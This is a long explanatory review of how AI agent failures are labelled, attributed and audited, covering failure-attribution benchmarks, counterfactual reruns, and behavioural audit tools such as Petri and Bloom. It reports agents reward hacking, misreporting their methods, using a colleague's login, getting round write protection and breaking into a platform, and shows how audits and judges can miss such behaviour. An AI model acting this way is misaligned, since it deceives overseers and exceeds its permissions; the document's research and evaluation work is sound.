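Two annotators, one of them Xia, labelled 300 wrong answers without seeing the rules' labels. They agreed on 213 and then resolved their disagreements on the rest. The rules had labelled 74 answers as integration failures, but the final human labels put only 16 in that category, so at least 58 of the 74 did not match the human labels. The annotators more often chose "conversion", meaning that the model had the right evidence but gave the wrong name, value or format.

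Xia recommends using the rules to describe overall patterns, not to diagnose single answers. But the overall patterns can be wrong too, because errors that mostly go in one direction don't cancel out. In one test, the rules attributed 52.5% of answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to integration failures, but the human audit gives good reason to doubt that figure.

### Which failures get reliable labels?

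Fei and colleagues say that failures are easier to label when they leave concrete artefacts, such as a code file that contradicts the report. In one of their runs, an agent claimed to have used an advanced method for modelling gravitational waves, but anyone who can read its code can see that it used a hand-written approximation instead.

In another run, the agent completed a reproducible experiment, but it answered a different question from the one in the task. The experts labelled this "frame-lock", meaning the agent settled on one view of the problem and never reconsidered it. To apply this label, an annotator has to judge when a reasonable researcher would have changed course, and Fei and colleagues are less confident in their labels for this kind of failure.

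The Harbor-Index results partly support the idea. The judge was reasonably reliable on syntax errors, missing files and environments that blocked the agent's work, which all tend to leave an error message or an obvious gap. It also did well on wrong factual answers and bugs in code, where it could compare the agent's work with a reference solution. It did badly on "unverified claim", the label for an agent that declares success without running an available check, and applied that label only about a tenth as often as it should have.

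But concrete evidence doesn't always lead to agreement. A timeout usually leaves an explicit error message, yet the judge's kappa on timeouts was only 0.48. When Shi and colleagues added detailed instructions to give timeouts priority, the judge stopped using the label and kappa fell to 0. A run that times out often also contains a bug or a wrong answer, so the judge may have labeled that problem instead.

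Overlapping definitions also make labelling harder for people. Two of the original Harbor-Index labels, "premature termination" and "plan over implementation", both describe an agent that announces its next step and then stops. Two annotators could agree on what happened in such a run and still choose different labels. One panel never used "premature termination". Changing one definition can also affect how other labels are used. When Shi and colleagues tightened "false success claim", the judge moved some of those cases to "unverified claim".

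Agreement also depends on how much of the trace an annotator has to check. In one of Sun and colleagues' conversations, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that weren't there. This error is easy to see by comparing the message with the map. But to decide that a conversation contains no invented claims, an annotator has to check every claim in it and decide how small an error to count. The experts agreed least on whether conversations contained invented claims. They agreed most (0.69) on whether the agents had combined their information, which they could settle by finding a single message that combined it.

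Even an accurate label may not explain why a run failed. Cemri and colleagues applied one of their taxonomies to 85 runs of 17 tasks that an agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The median failed run had four labels, compared with three for the median successful run. In another experiment, they asked models to predict whether a run had succeeded. On mathematics problems, the models' accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when they had to go through the taxonomy label by label first. The models found real flaws in successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed.

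The airline's expert worries most that the agent will change bookings without confirming who is asking. A general label such as "insufficient verification" would likely lead to the same problems that the Harbor-Index judge had with unverified claims. The airline could instead ask whether the agent requested proof of identity before it first changed a booking. A person or a model can answer that by finding one message and checking where it comes in the trace.

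## Can models find the step that made an agent fail?

Besides labelling a failure, a model can try to identify from the run's trace which agent was responsible and which step was the *decisive step*, the one that made the run fail. This task is called *failure attribution*. In recent tests, the strongest models still chose the wrong step in about half of short traces and in most long ones. Experts often disagree about the decisive step too, and even a step that everyone chooses may not have caused the failure.

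### Right agent, wrong step

Suppose the airline replaces its single agent with a team of four. A customer with bookings to Rome and Oslo asks for a refund on the Rome ticket, which is refundable.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the fare rules of the Rome booking |
| 2 | Lookup | Finds two bookings, Rome and Oslo |
| 3 | Lookup | Opens the Oslo fare rules |
| 4 | Lookup | Reports that the ticket is non-refundable |
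| 5 | Checker | Approves the report without comparing booking numbers |
| 6 | Writer | Tells the customer that the Rome ticket is non-refundable |

The expert's reference label is the lookup agent at step 3. A model's output is "lookup agent, step 4", which is the right agent but the wrong step. As in the earlier refund trace, the model has identified a later effect of the mistake rather than its origin.

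Researchers score the two parts of the answer separately:

- agent-level accuracy = traces with the right agent / all traces
- step-level accuracy = traces with the right step / all traces

Agent-level accuracy is usually higher than step-level accuracy because a trace has fewer agents than steps. Here the lookup agent takes three of the six steps, so a randomly chosen step has a 50% chance of belonging to the right agent.

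Some studies also report step-level accuracy with tolerance, which counts any answer within δ steps of the reference as correct. With δ = 1, the model's answer of step 4 would be correct. This is reasonable when neighbouring steps belong to one action, but it also makes lucky guesses more likely. If the error is equally likely to be at any step of a nine-step trace, a random guess is right 11% of the time without tolerance and 31% with δ = 1.

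The reference label also depends on how researchers define the decisive step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that much later work builds on, defines it as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. In the airline's trace, that is step 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines it as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and treats a mistake as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it. Under that definition, the decisive step is step 5 and the checker is responsible, so a model that answered "lookup agent, step 3" would be wrong about both the agent and the step.

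### From Who&When to current models

Who&When has 184 failed traces. In each, experts marked one agent and one step as the cause of the failure. Traces from agent teams that a program assembled for the task average 9 steps, while those from a hand-built team average 29.

Its developers tried three ways of prompting a model. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace before answering. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive. In binary search, it judges which half of the trace contains the decisive step, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was 53.5% accurate, but the best accuracy for identifying the decisive step was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

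Missing information explains part of this. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In the airline's trace, a reader couldn't tell whether the lookup agent ignored the word "Rome" or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers using these logs couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures.

Its own benchmark has 220 failed traces with the inputs included. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, achieved these results when it also had the correct answer to the task or the outcome of its tests:

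| Method | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Judge that can look up any step | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same judge with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The look-up judge's step-level accuracy fell from 30% to 17% when the judge wasn't given the inputs and the description of the system. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems, perhaps because a poor early plan can do no visible damage until much later. Step-level accuracy on Magentic-One was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the trace and 52% when it came in the last third.

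Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
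| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages fit a test set of only 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the right step in those traces is a difference of one trace. The gap between finding the right agent and finding the right step is much larger. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long traces but the right step in only 36%.

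In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark every harmful error in a run, not just one. They collected 2,790 runs of agents answering difficult questions by searching the web, and divided each run into spans, which are groups of steps with a shared purpose. Their test set has 1,000 runs, averaging 12 spans each.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 21.9% when it just read the run, and 54.9% with DRIFT, a procedure that lists the agent's claims, checks the evidence for each one, and traces which later steps relied on unsupported claims. But it identified the first error in only 24.1% of runs, and in 12% of the harder ones. The experts' labels may favour models slightly, because two models proposed errors before the experts reviewed each run, which could have anchored the experts.

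The first error isn't necessarily the decisive one either, since Wang and colleagues also found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs.

Answers are more reliable when the question is coarser. *Verifying the Verifiers* asks only whether the agent or the task was at fault in software engineering tests. People agreed with a kappa of 0.929, and the best judge, which could run code, reached 0.833. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, studied security repairs that passed their tests but left a vulnerability in the code. When they repeated the analysis or changed the judge, the type of mistake identified stayed the same more often than the turn identified as its start.

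### Planted faults can give themselves away

Researchers can avoid relying on expert labels by planting faults, which means inserting errors themselves so that they know which step is wrong. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs made this way. It replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts an error at one step and lets the agent continue. It keeps the run only if the agent then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark.

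However, inserting a fault can leave traces of its own. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words without seeing the rest of the run, so it can't detect, for example, that step 3 contradicts step 1. It still found the planted fault in all 311 runs from one of the benchmark's agent systems and in 95% of runs from another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the fault in 56% to 59% of the first system's runs.

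That first system has an even simpler giveaway. The agent's written reasoning stops after the planted fault, so picking the last step with reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these runs, and both scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9 points, so they weren't relying on this giveaway.

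Planted faults can also make a poor method look as good as a better one. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier both found 50.3% of errors. But the classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 would therefore be the better choice for an airline, whose agents' failures are natural. The type of task may explain some of the difference, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the failures in general agent tasks were natural.

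The same problem could affect a model trained on planted faults. *AgenTracer* uses planted faults and reruns to train a small model, but also tests it on Who&When's natural failures, where the model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. That result is better evidence than a high score on more planted faults would be.

### When experts defend different steps

Experts have to label natural failures, and they may have good reasons to choose different steps. In the airline's trace, one expert might choose step 3, where the wrong fare rules entered the conversation. Another might choose step 5, because lookups will sometimes go wrong and the checker is there to catch those errors. If the benchmark accepts only step 3, a model that chooses step 5 scores zero.

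In and colleagues kept every expert's opinion. Three experts independently read all 289 traces and decided whether each step contributed to the failure. For each step they marked, they also wrote what was wrong and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

Some of this disagreement probably arose because experts missed problems. The longer traces averaged 33 steps and took each expert about 31 minutes, or less than a minute per step. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so these figures don't measure how often they would disagree about the most important step.

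To score a model, In and colleagues compare its ranking of the steps with the experts' ranking. Their measure, nDCG, gives more credit for putting widely marked steps near the top:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the share of experts who marked the step that the model ranks in position i. Dividing the model's DCG by the DCG of the experts' ranking gives nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose all three experts mark step 3, two mark step 5 and one marks step 4. A model that ranks the steps 5, 3, 4 scores 0.92, and a model that lists only step 5 scores 0.42. Both would score zero if step 3 were the only accepted answer and only the top choice counted.

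The researchers ran each model three times and ranked steps by how often the model marked them. They scored the rankings with a version of nDCG that gives extra weight to steps on which experts agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long traces and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining single runs of three different models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

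In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at attribution because they accepted only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but nDCG is also easier to score well on because it gives credit for several steps. A score of 0.44 would be easier to interpret if we also knew how one expert scores against the other two.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

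Even if all three experts choose step 3, they may be wrong about the cause. The airline's instructions might discourage refunds so strongly that the agents would have refused this one even after reading the correct fare rules. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished trace can't show whether something caused the failure or only came before it. Before claiming that an agent failed because of something in its history, researchers should change that part and run the agent again.

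For the airline, the test would work like this:

1. *Save the state.* Just after step 3, save the booking database, the conversation and the internal state of the running program.
2. *Check the copy.* Continue from the saved copy without changing anything, and compare the result with the original run.
3. *Change one thing.* Replace the Oslo fare rules in the conversation with the Rome rules.
4. *Continue and compare.* Let the same agents finish the task, and compare the results with those of unchanged reruns.

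Editing the conversation is enough only if the mistake didn't change anything outside it. If the lookup agent had cancelled the Oslo booking, the corrected agents would still be working with a cancelled booking. The test would have to start before the cancellation or also restore the booking.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change, which test different explanations.

| Change to the history | Airline example | Question |
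|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | Show the Rome rules instead of the Oslo rules | Did the error matter? |
| Change the source | Attribute the same wrong statement to the customer | Does it matter who said it? |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace old messages with harmless ones | Is the length of the history the problem? |
| Insert an error | Put the Oslo rules into a successful run | Can this error cause the failure? |

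Comparisons of this kind can also measure how much a cause matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier bugs had been correctly repaired, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

One rerun isn't enough because language models can act differently each time. Suppose the airline's agents wrongly refuse this refund 80% of the time. An irrelevant change would then appear to fix the problem in 20% of reruns. If an engineer tried three irrelevant changes, once each, there would be a 49% chance that at least one seemed to work.

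Repeated runs also need controls. The rerun method in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* picks up to three suspect steps, gives the agent a hint to avoid the suspected mistake at each one, and checks whether the agent's next three steps improve. With reruns, the judge found the right step in about six more of the 220 traces than it did without them. But a useful hint might improve the agent's behaviour even at a step that didn't cause the failure. Giving a similar hint at a different step would test for this. REFLECT, another method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, includes this kind of control.

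The saved copy can also be faulty in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They continued each with a fixed script, so no language model could add variation. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies didn't include the random-number generator's position, so they all had the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Saving that position removed the differences.

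The script retried failed tools, so it still reached the same final result in every run. The experiment shows that copies can match each other and still be wrong, but it doesn't show that such errors change conclusions about real agents.

### What the reporting standard asks for

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers who attribute a failure to an agent's history should report:

- rerun evidence for each claim, or a method of attribution that they have validated on representative cases checked by reruns, with its accuracy and uncertainty
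- a measured comparison between the restored copy and the original run, including unchanged control runs
- evidence that the comparison would detect a difference if there were one

The comparison can be exact or statistical. Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model. In one small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and the answers matched in none of the four comparisons. When exact replay is impossible, researchers can run both versions many times and check that the results differ by no more than a margin set in advance.

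None of the existing rerun methods reviewed, including Who&When Pro, reports the measured comparison. Who&When Pro's labels are therefore less certain than its design suggests, because an agent that succeeded once might have failed on a second attempt even without the planted fault.

### Reruns or experts?

The number of runs a rerun test needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. If correcting the fare rules cut wrong refusals from 80% to 20%, about ten runs with the correction and ten without would usually be enough to detect the difference. If it cut them only to 60%, the airline would need about 80 of each. Adding a third set with neutral text would bring the total to about 240 runs to test one claim about one trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed study, which they haven't run, would need 6,912 continuations in its main part (288 saved states × 8 versions of the history × 3 repeats).

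The experts in the study by In and colleagues spent 346 hours on 289 traces, or about 1.2 hours to get three opinions on each trace. This takes a lot of time, but it lets experts consider every step, while reruns test only the changes someone has thought to make. Experts can also read traces from real customers, even when the original conditions may be impossible to restore for a rerun.

Reruns take much less compute when a program can check the result without a language model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does this for τ-bench, an airline and retail test that scores the final state of a database. It looks for the earliest change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. This needs very little compute, but it would miss step 3 in the airline's trace because the agents never changed the database. It would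 instead label the failure an omission and choose the point where the agents gave up.

A sensible compromise is to have experts or a judge label all the traces, then test a random sample of the labels with reruns to estimate how often the labelled causes affect the outcome. The proposed standard allows this.

Reruns won't settle every disagreement between experts. The customer would probably have received the refund if either the lookup agent had opened the Rome rules at step 3 or the checker had compared the booking numbers at step 5. Reruns could confirm both experts' explanations, but the airline would still have to decide which agent to change.

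## Do auditing agents and human reviewers flag the same behaviour?

Reading failed traces reveals only the weaknesses that have already caused a failure. Developers can look for others with an automated behavioural audit, in which one language model puts another into situations where it might misbehave. Human reviewers and the models that score these audits often agree about what happened in a given conversation. There is much less evidence that the audits produce conversations that would expose the behaviour experts worry about.

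### How an automated audit works

An audit uses three models. The *auditor* sets up a situation and plays everyone and everything in it except the *target*, the model under test. A *judge* then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

Suppose the airline wants to know whether its agent changes bookings without confirming who is asking. An engineer describes this concern in a short instruction called a seed. The auditor invents a customer and writes their messages. When the agent looks up a booking, the auditor makes up the database's reply, so the agent never touches a real booking. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. At the end, the judge gives a score from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 10 and cites the messages that support it.

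Petri, a widely used open-source tool, works this way. It comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, according to its documentation, *Inspect Petri* (Meridian Labs). One dimension is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs now develops Petri, currently in version 3, with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

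Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour, while its companion Bloom measures how often a single one occurs. Bloom works in four stages:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. *Ideation.* It writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. *Rollout.* An auditor runs each scenario with the target.
4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each transcript, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

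Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom also began at Anthropic, and Meridian Labs now recommends Petri Bloom, a version that runs on Petri, in its documentation. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, lists version 0.2.2, released in April.

### Forty hand-labelled transcripts

To test the judge in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, including blackmail and sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. In figures published by Anthropic, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had 0.23.

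The comparison favoured the two Claude models because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes, though they finished the instructions before labelling the 40 transcripts.

Rank correlation measures only whether the judge and the humans put the transcripts in a similar order, but Bloom also depends on them agreeing about which transcripts score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most often on low and high scores. The few large disagreements involved highly technical transcripts or borderline behaviour, and the researchers found no systematic error in them.

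This is encouraging, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each had only about three, and a judge that ranked three transcripts at random would get the order right one time in six. The judge could therefore be useless on the one behaviour the airline cares about, even though the overall correlation is high.

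The researchers also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank. Scores in real audits can be much more lopsided. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) ran 900 audits of coding agents, and about seven in ten received the lowest possible score on how far the agent exceeded the user's instructions. A correlation measured on a sample like that would probably be lower.

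Gupta and colleagues don't report how well two people agreed on the 40 transcripts, so we can't compare 0.86 with the level of agreement between humans. Agreement between model judges is no substitute, because Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated more strongly with Opus 4.1's (0.85) than with the humans' (0.75).

### The tenth planted behaviour

The researchers also tested whole audits by instructing a Claude model to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users, defending inanimate objects or becoming steadily more cheerful. For each oddity, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with an ordinary one, and repeated this three times. The judge couldn't see the instruction. For nine of the ten oddities, Bloom found the behaviour clearly more often in the instructed model.

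The exception was self-promotion. When Bloom had example transcripts to work from, its elicitation rate was about 57% for the instructed model and 65% for the ordinary one. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Bloom's measurement therefore seems to have been right, even though it did not separate the two models. The assumption that an ordinary model would rarely promote itself was wrong.

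Comparing scores couldn't have revealed this, which is a good reason to read transcripts whenever an audit gives a surprising result. However, the researchers describe reading transcripts this way only for the case that counted against Bloom. Some of the nine successes might also look different on a close reading.

The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers gave Bloom the same description of each behaviour that they had used to instruct the model, so Bloom did not have to work out what to look for. The airline could use Bloom to measure how often its agent skips identity checks, but only if somebody had already thought to test for that.

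### What the auditor is told can change what it finds

A judge can score only the conversations it receives. If every customer the auditor invents gives a booking reference and passport number in the first message, the airline's agent never has a chance to skip the identity check. The judge will correctly give each conversation a 1, and a human reviewer would agree, but the audit will still have missed the weakness.

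The choice of auditor can have a large effect. Gupta and colleagues had four auditor models run the same scenarios on models with planted behaviours. For the model meant to become more cheerful, GPT-5 found a difference of about one point from the ordinary model, while the other auditors found about six.

In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested whether extra background material changes what an auditor finds. They used Petri to audit coding agents for three behaviours: carrying out harmful instructions, sycophancy, and *reward hacking*, which here means making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Some auditors received only the standard instructions. Others could also browse a real codebase (the source code of a working program) for inspiration, or read transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a related benchmark.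 Each combination had 20 audits, and three judge models scored nearly all of them. These are the average scores for reward hacking:

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

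When Grok 4.5 was both auditor and target, the average was 1.3 or 9.1, depending on what the auditor was given to read. A developer might release the model after seeing only the first figure but hold it back after seeing only the second.

When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors the target's transcripts along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, the scores rose, but the abstract alone produced most of the increase. This suggests that the improvement didn't come mainly from learning the target's habits from its transcripts. The abstract describes coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly, which probably gave the auditors a better idea of what kind of situation to create. When the researchers used an earlier study's instructions for reward hacking, the transcripts made no clear difference.

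The codebase had a more consistent effect, lowering scores in three of the four pairs under the earlier study's instructions too. In the original experiment, the two GPT-5.6 pairs already scored so low that their scores could hardly fall further. Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations. The codebase may limit what the auditor comes up with, so that it misses real weaknesses. Or it may make the situation more realistic, and the target may cheat less when the work seems real. In the second case, the lower score would be closer to what users would experience. The judges rated the two Grok-auditor pairs as noticeably more realistic with the codebase, and reward hacking fell in those same pairs. This fits the second explanation, but it is weak evidence because the judges barely agreed with each other about realism.

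Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful instructions. The comparison for harmful instructions was also incomplete because GPT-5.6's safety filters blocked the model from auditing that behaviour unless it had the codebase.

The judges' scores for behaviour agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 for harmful instructions, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. Alpha measures how similarly the judges score the *same* transcript. The gap between 1.3 and 9.1 comes mostly from different conversations, so even an alpha of 1 would not close it. No human scored these transcripts, so the judges may share an error that makes certain kinds of scenario look worse than they are.

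Human reviewers have found that a low score can mean the target had no opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that made audits more realistic, after which several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the opportunities, which now came later and among more everyday material. Lim and Neo had the same problem with audits meant to test whether an agent would use a colleague's login details, because in some audits the agent never came across them. A judge that could answer "no opportunity" would separate these cases from good behaviour.

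Auditors can also report problems that aren't there. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for findings that scored as more concerning on a Petri-based measure. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they needed to include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low.

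An elicitation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which auditor produced it and what that auditor was told. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before the main study. The trial should also vary the material given to the auditor, because in their table this material made a bigger difference than the choice of auditor.

### Harms the judge missed

AI judges and people can also disagree about the same text. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (December 2025), Said and Sani sent harmful requests in English and Hausa to three leading models. They had written the requests in advance, so there was no auditing agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 1,440 responses as safe or unsafe, and two safety experts labelled 270 of them.

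The judge matched the experts' labels on 234 responses, or 86.7%. It flagged about 10 responses that the experts considered safe, and missed 26 that they considered unsafe. Said and Sani describe the missed harms as subtle. The judge's self-reported confidence averaged 0.99 across its labels, so it would have been little help in finding these errors.

The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is the 26 unsafe responses the judge labelled safe divided by all 270 responses. The experts considered roughly 193 responses unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of those. It labelled about 93 responses safe, and the experts considered more than a quarter of these unsafe, so the error rate is higher still for anyone relying on the judge's approval.

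Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between the two experts, but calculating kappa from the judge's hits and misses against the experts' labels also gives about 0.692. The published figure may therefore be the judge's agreement with the experts. If so, the experts' agreement with each other, which is the benchmark for the judge, is unknown.

The researchers also suspected that the judge favoured a model from its own family. On a smaller sample of 150 responses across three models, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, compared with 18% for a GPT-4o judge. Both judges rated the same share of Claude's responses safe. If each model had 50 responses, the difference for Gemini is only four responses, which is too few to establish a bias.

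### A reviewer who misread the rubric

In Lim and Neo's audits, the human reviewer, not the judges, departed from the written standard. Their auditor takes over a real coding session partway through and continues it, and a separate judge checks for each of three behaviours. To test the judges, one person reviewed ten audits for each behaviour without seeing the judges' verdicts or the models' names.

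| Behaviour | Audits the reviewer could decide | Same verdict as the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's login details | 10 | 10 |
| Getting round a file's write protection | 8 | 8 |
| Changing files when the user only asked a question | 10 | 7 |

Kappa for the third behaviour was 0.44. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documents. The reviewer didn't count these edits, but the rubric covers any file that the agent edits, creates or deletes while answering. Lim and Neo concluded that the reviewer had misread the rubric and kept the judge's verdicts.

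The rubric's wording supports Lim and Neo's decision to use the judge's labels rather than the reviewer's, but that decision had a large effect on the results. If the reviewer's labels were correct, only about 55% of the judge's flags for this behaviour would be correct, and the reported rates, from 6% of audits for GPT-5.6 Terra to 31% for Kimi K3, would be much too high.

An unrequested change to a comment is an instance of the failure pattern, but an expert could reasonably decide that it isn't serious enough to act on. The judge was asked whether the pattern was present, while the reviewer also seems to have considered whether it mattered. A second question about the importance of the edit would have recorded both views.

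The perfect scores on the other two behaviours also need caution. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69% on similar cases, and eight out of eight with a rate as low as 63%. Lim and Neo say the check could detect a badly miscalibrated judge but couldn't measure its error rate precisely.

### Do these results answer red teamers' doubts?

Red teamers provoke failures in a system so that its developers can fix them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed red teamers and people in related jobs in China. Of the 15 in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. They said the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly and didn't fit their needs. One, who worked for a social media company, said that harmful content "often demands human thinking to detect".

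The participants were discussing tools other than Petri and Bloom, and more than half of them had under a year's experience. Some also found AI useful for tasks such as writing variations of test material. Still, their complaints are specific enough to compare with the evidence.

Opus 4.1's correlation with human scores and the near-perfect results on two of Lim and Neo's behaviours partly answer the complaint about accuracy. They suggest that a good judge with a clear rubric can recognise many of the same behaviours as people. But Bloom's developers labelled their own 40 transcripts, and Lim and Neo had a single reviewer. The study with two outside experts found that the judge missed subtle harms, as the social media red teamer would have expected.

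Better models haven't removed these doubts. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how a large group of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR's small team used AI to analyse the agents' transcripts, of which there were about 1,300, some of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators still had doubts about the AI's analysis. They used it anyway because there was far too much for people to read.

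Agreement statistics can't refute the complaint that the tools don't match red teamers' needs, because a judge can score every transcript correctly even when the auditor is testing for the wrong thing. One participant wanted experts from different fields to contribute the examples and principles a tool would use. Petri allows something close to this, since anyone can write new seeds and scoring dimensions. But an expert's seeds may not lead to the conversations the expert had in mind, and Slater and colleagues' results give good reason to check.

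None of these studies had red teamers and an auditing agent test the same target independently and then compared the weaknesses they found. The airline could do this on a small scale. Its support-desk expert and Petri would independently test the same agent, using the same number of conversations. A second expert would then match findings that share a root cause, without knowing whether each came from the first expert or Petri. If the first expert found the missing identity check and Petri didn't, the airline could read Petri's transcripts to see whether the judge had missed the problem or the auditor had never created a situation where it could occur.

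## How do AI-found software flaws fare when experts check them?

Software security offers a much larger test than the audits of AI agents. Language models now search the source code of widely used programs for flaws that an attacker could use. Outside security researchers and *maintainers*, the people who look after a program's code, then decide whether each reported flaw is real and whether it needs fixing.

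Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. By May it had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers judged over 90% of the findings they checked to be real. But maintainers often rate the findings as less serious than the model did, and sometimes don't consider them security problems at all.

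### From candidate to public record

Anthropic's findings usually go through four stages, which settle different questions.

1. *Discovery.* The model reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions and writes a report. In the procedure described by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, another copy of the model then checks whether the flaw is real and interesting. The result is still only a candidate.
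2. *Triage.* One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw. If it is real, the firm rates its severity as critical, high, medium or low and writes a report for the maintainers.
3. *Maintainer review.* The maintainers decide whether the flaw is a security problem or an ordinary bug, how serious it is in their program, and whether to fix it.
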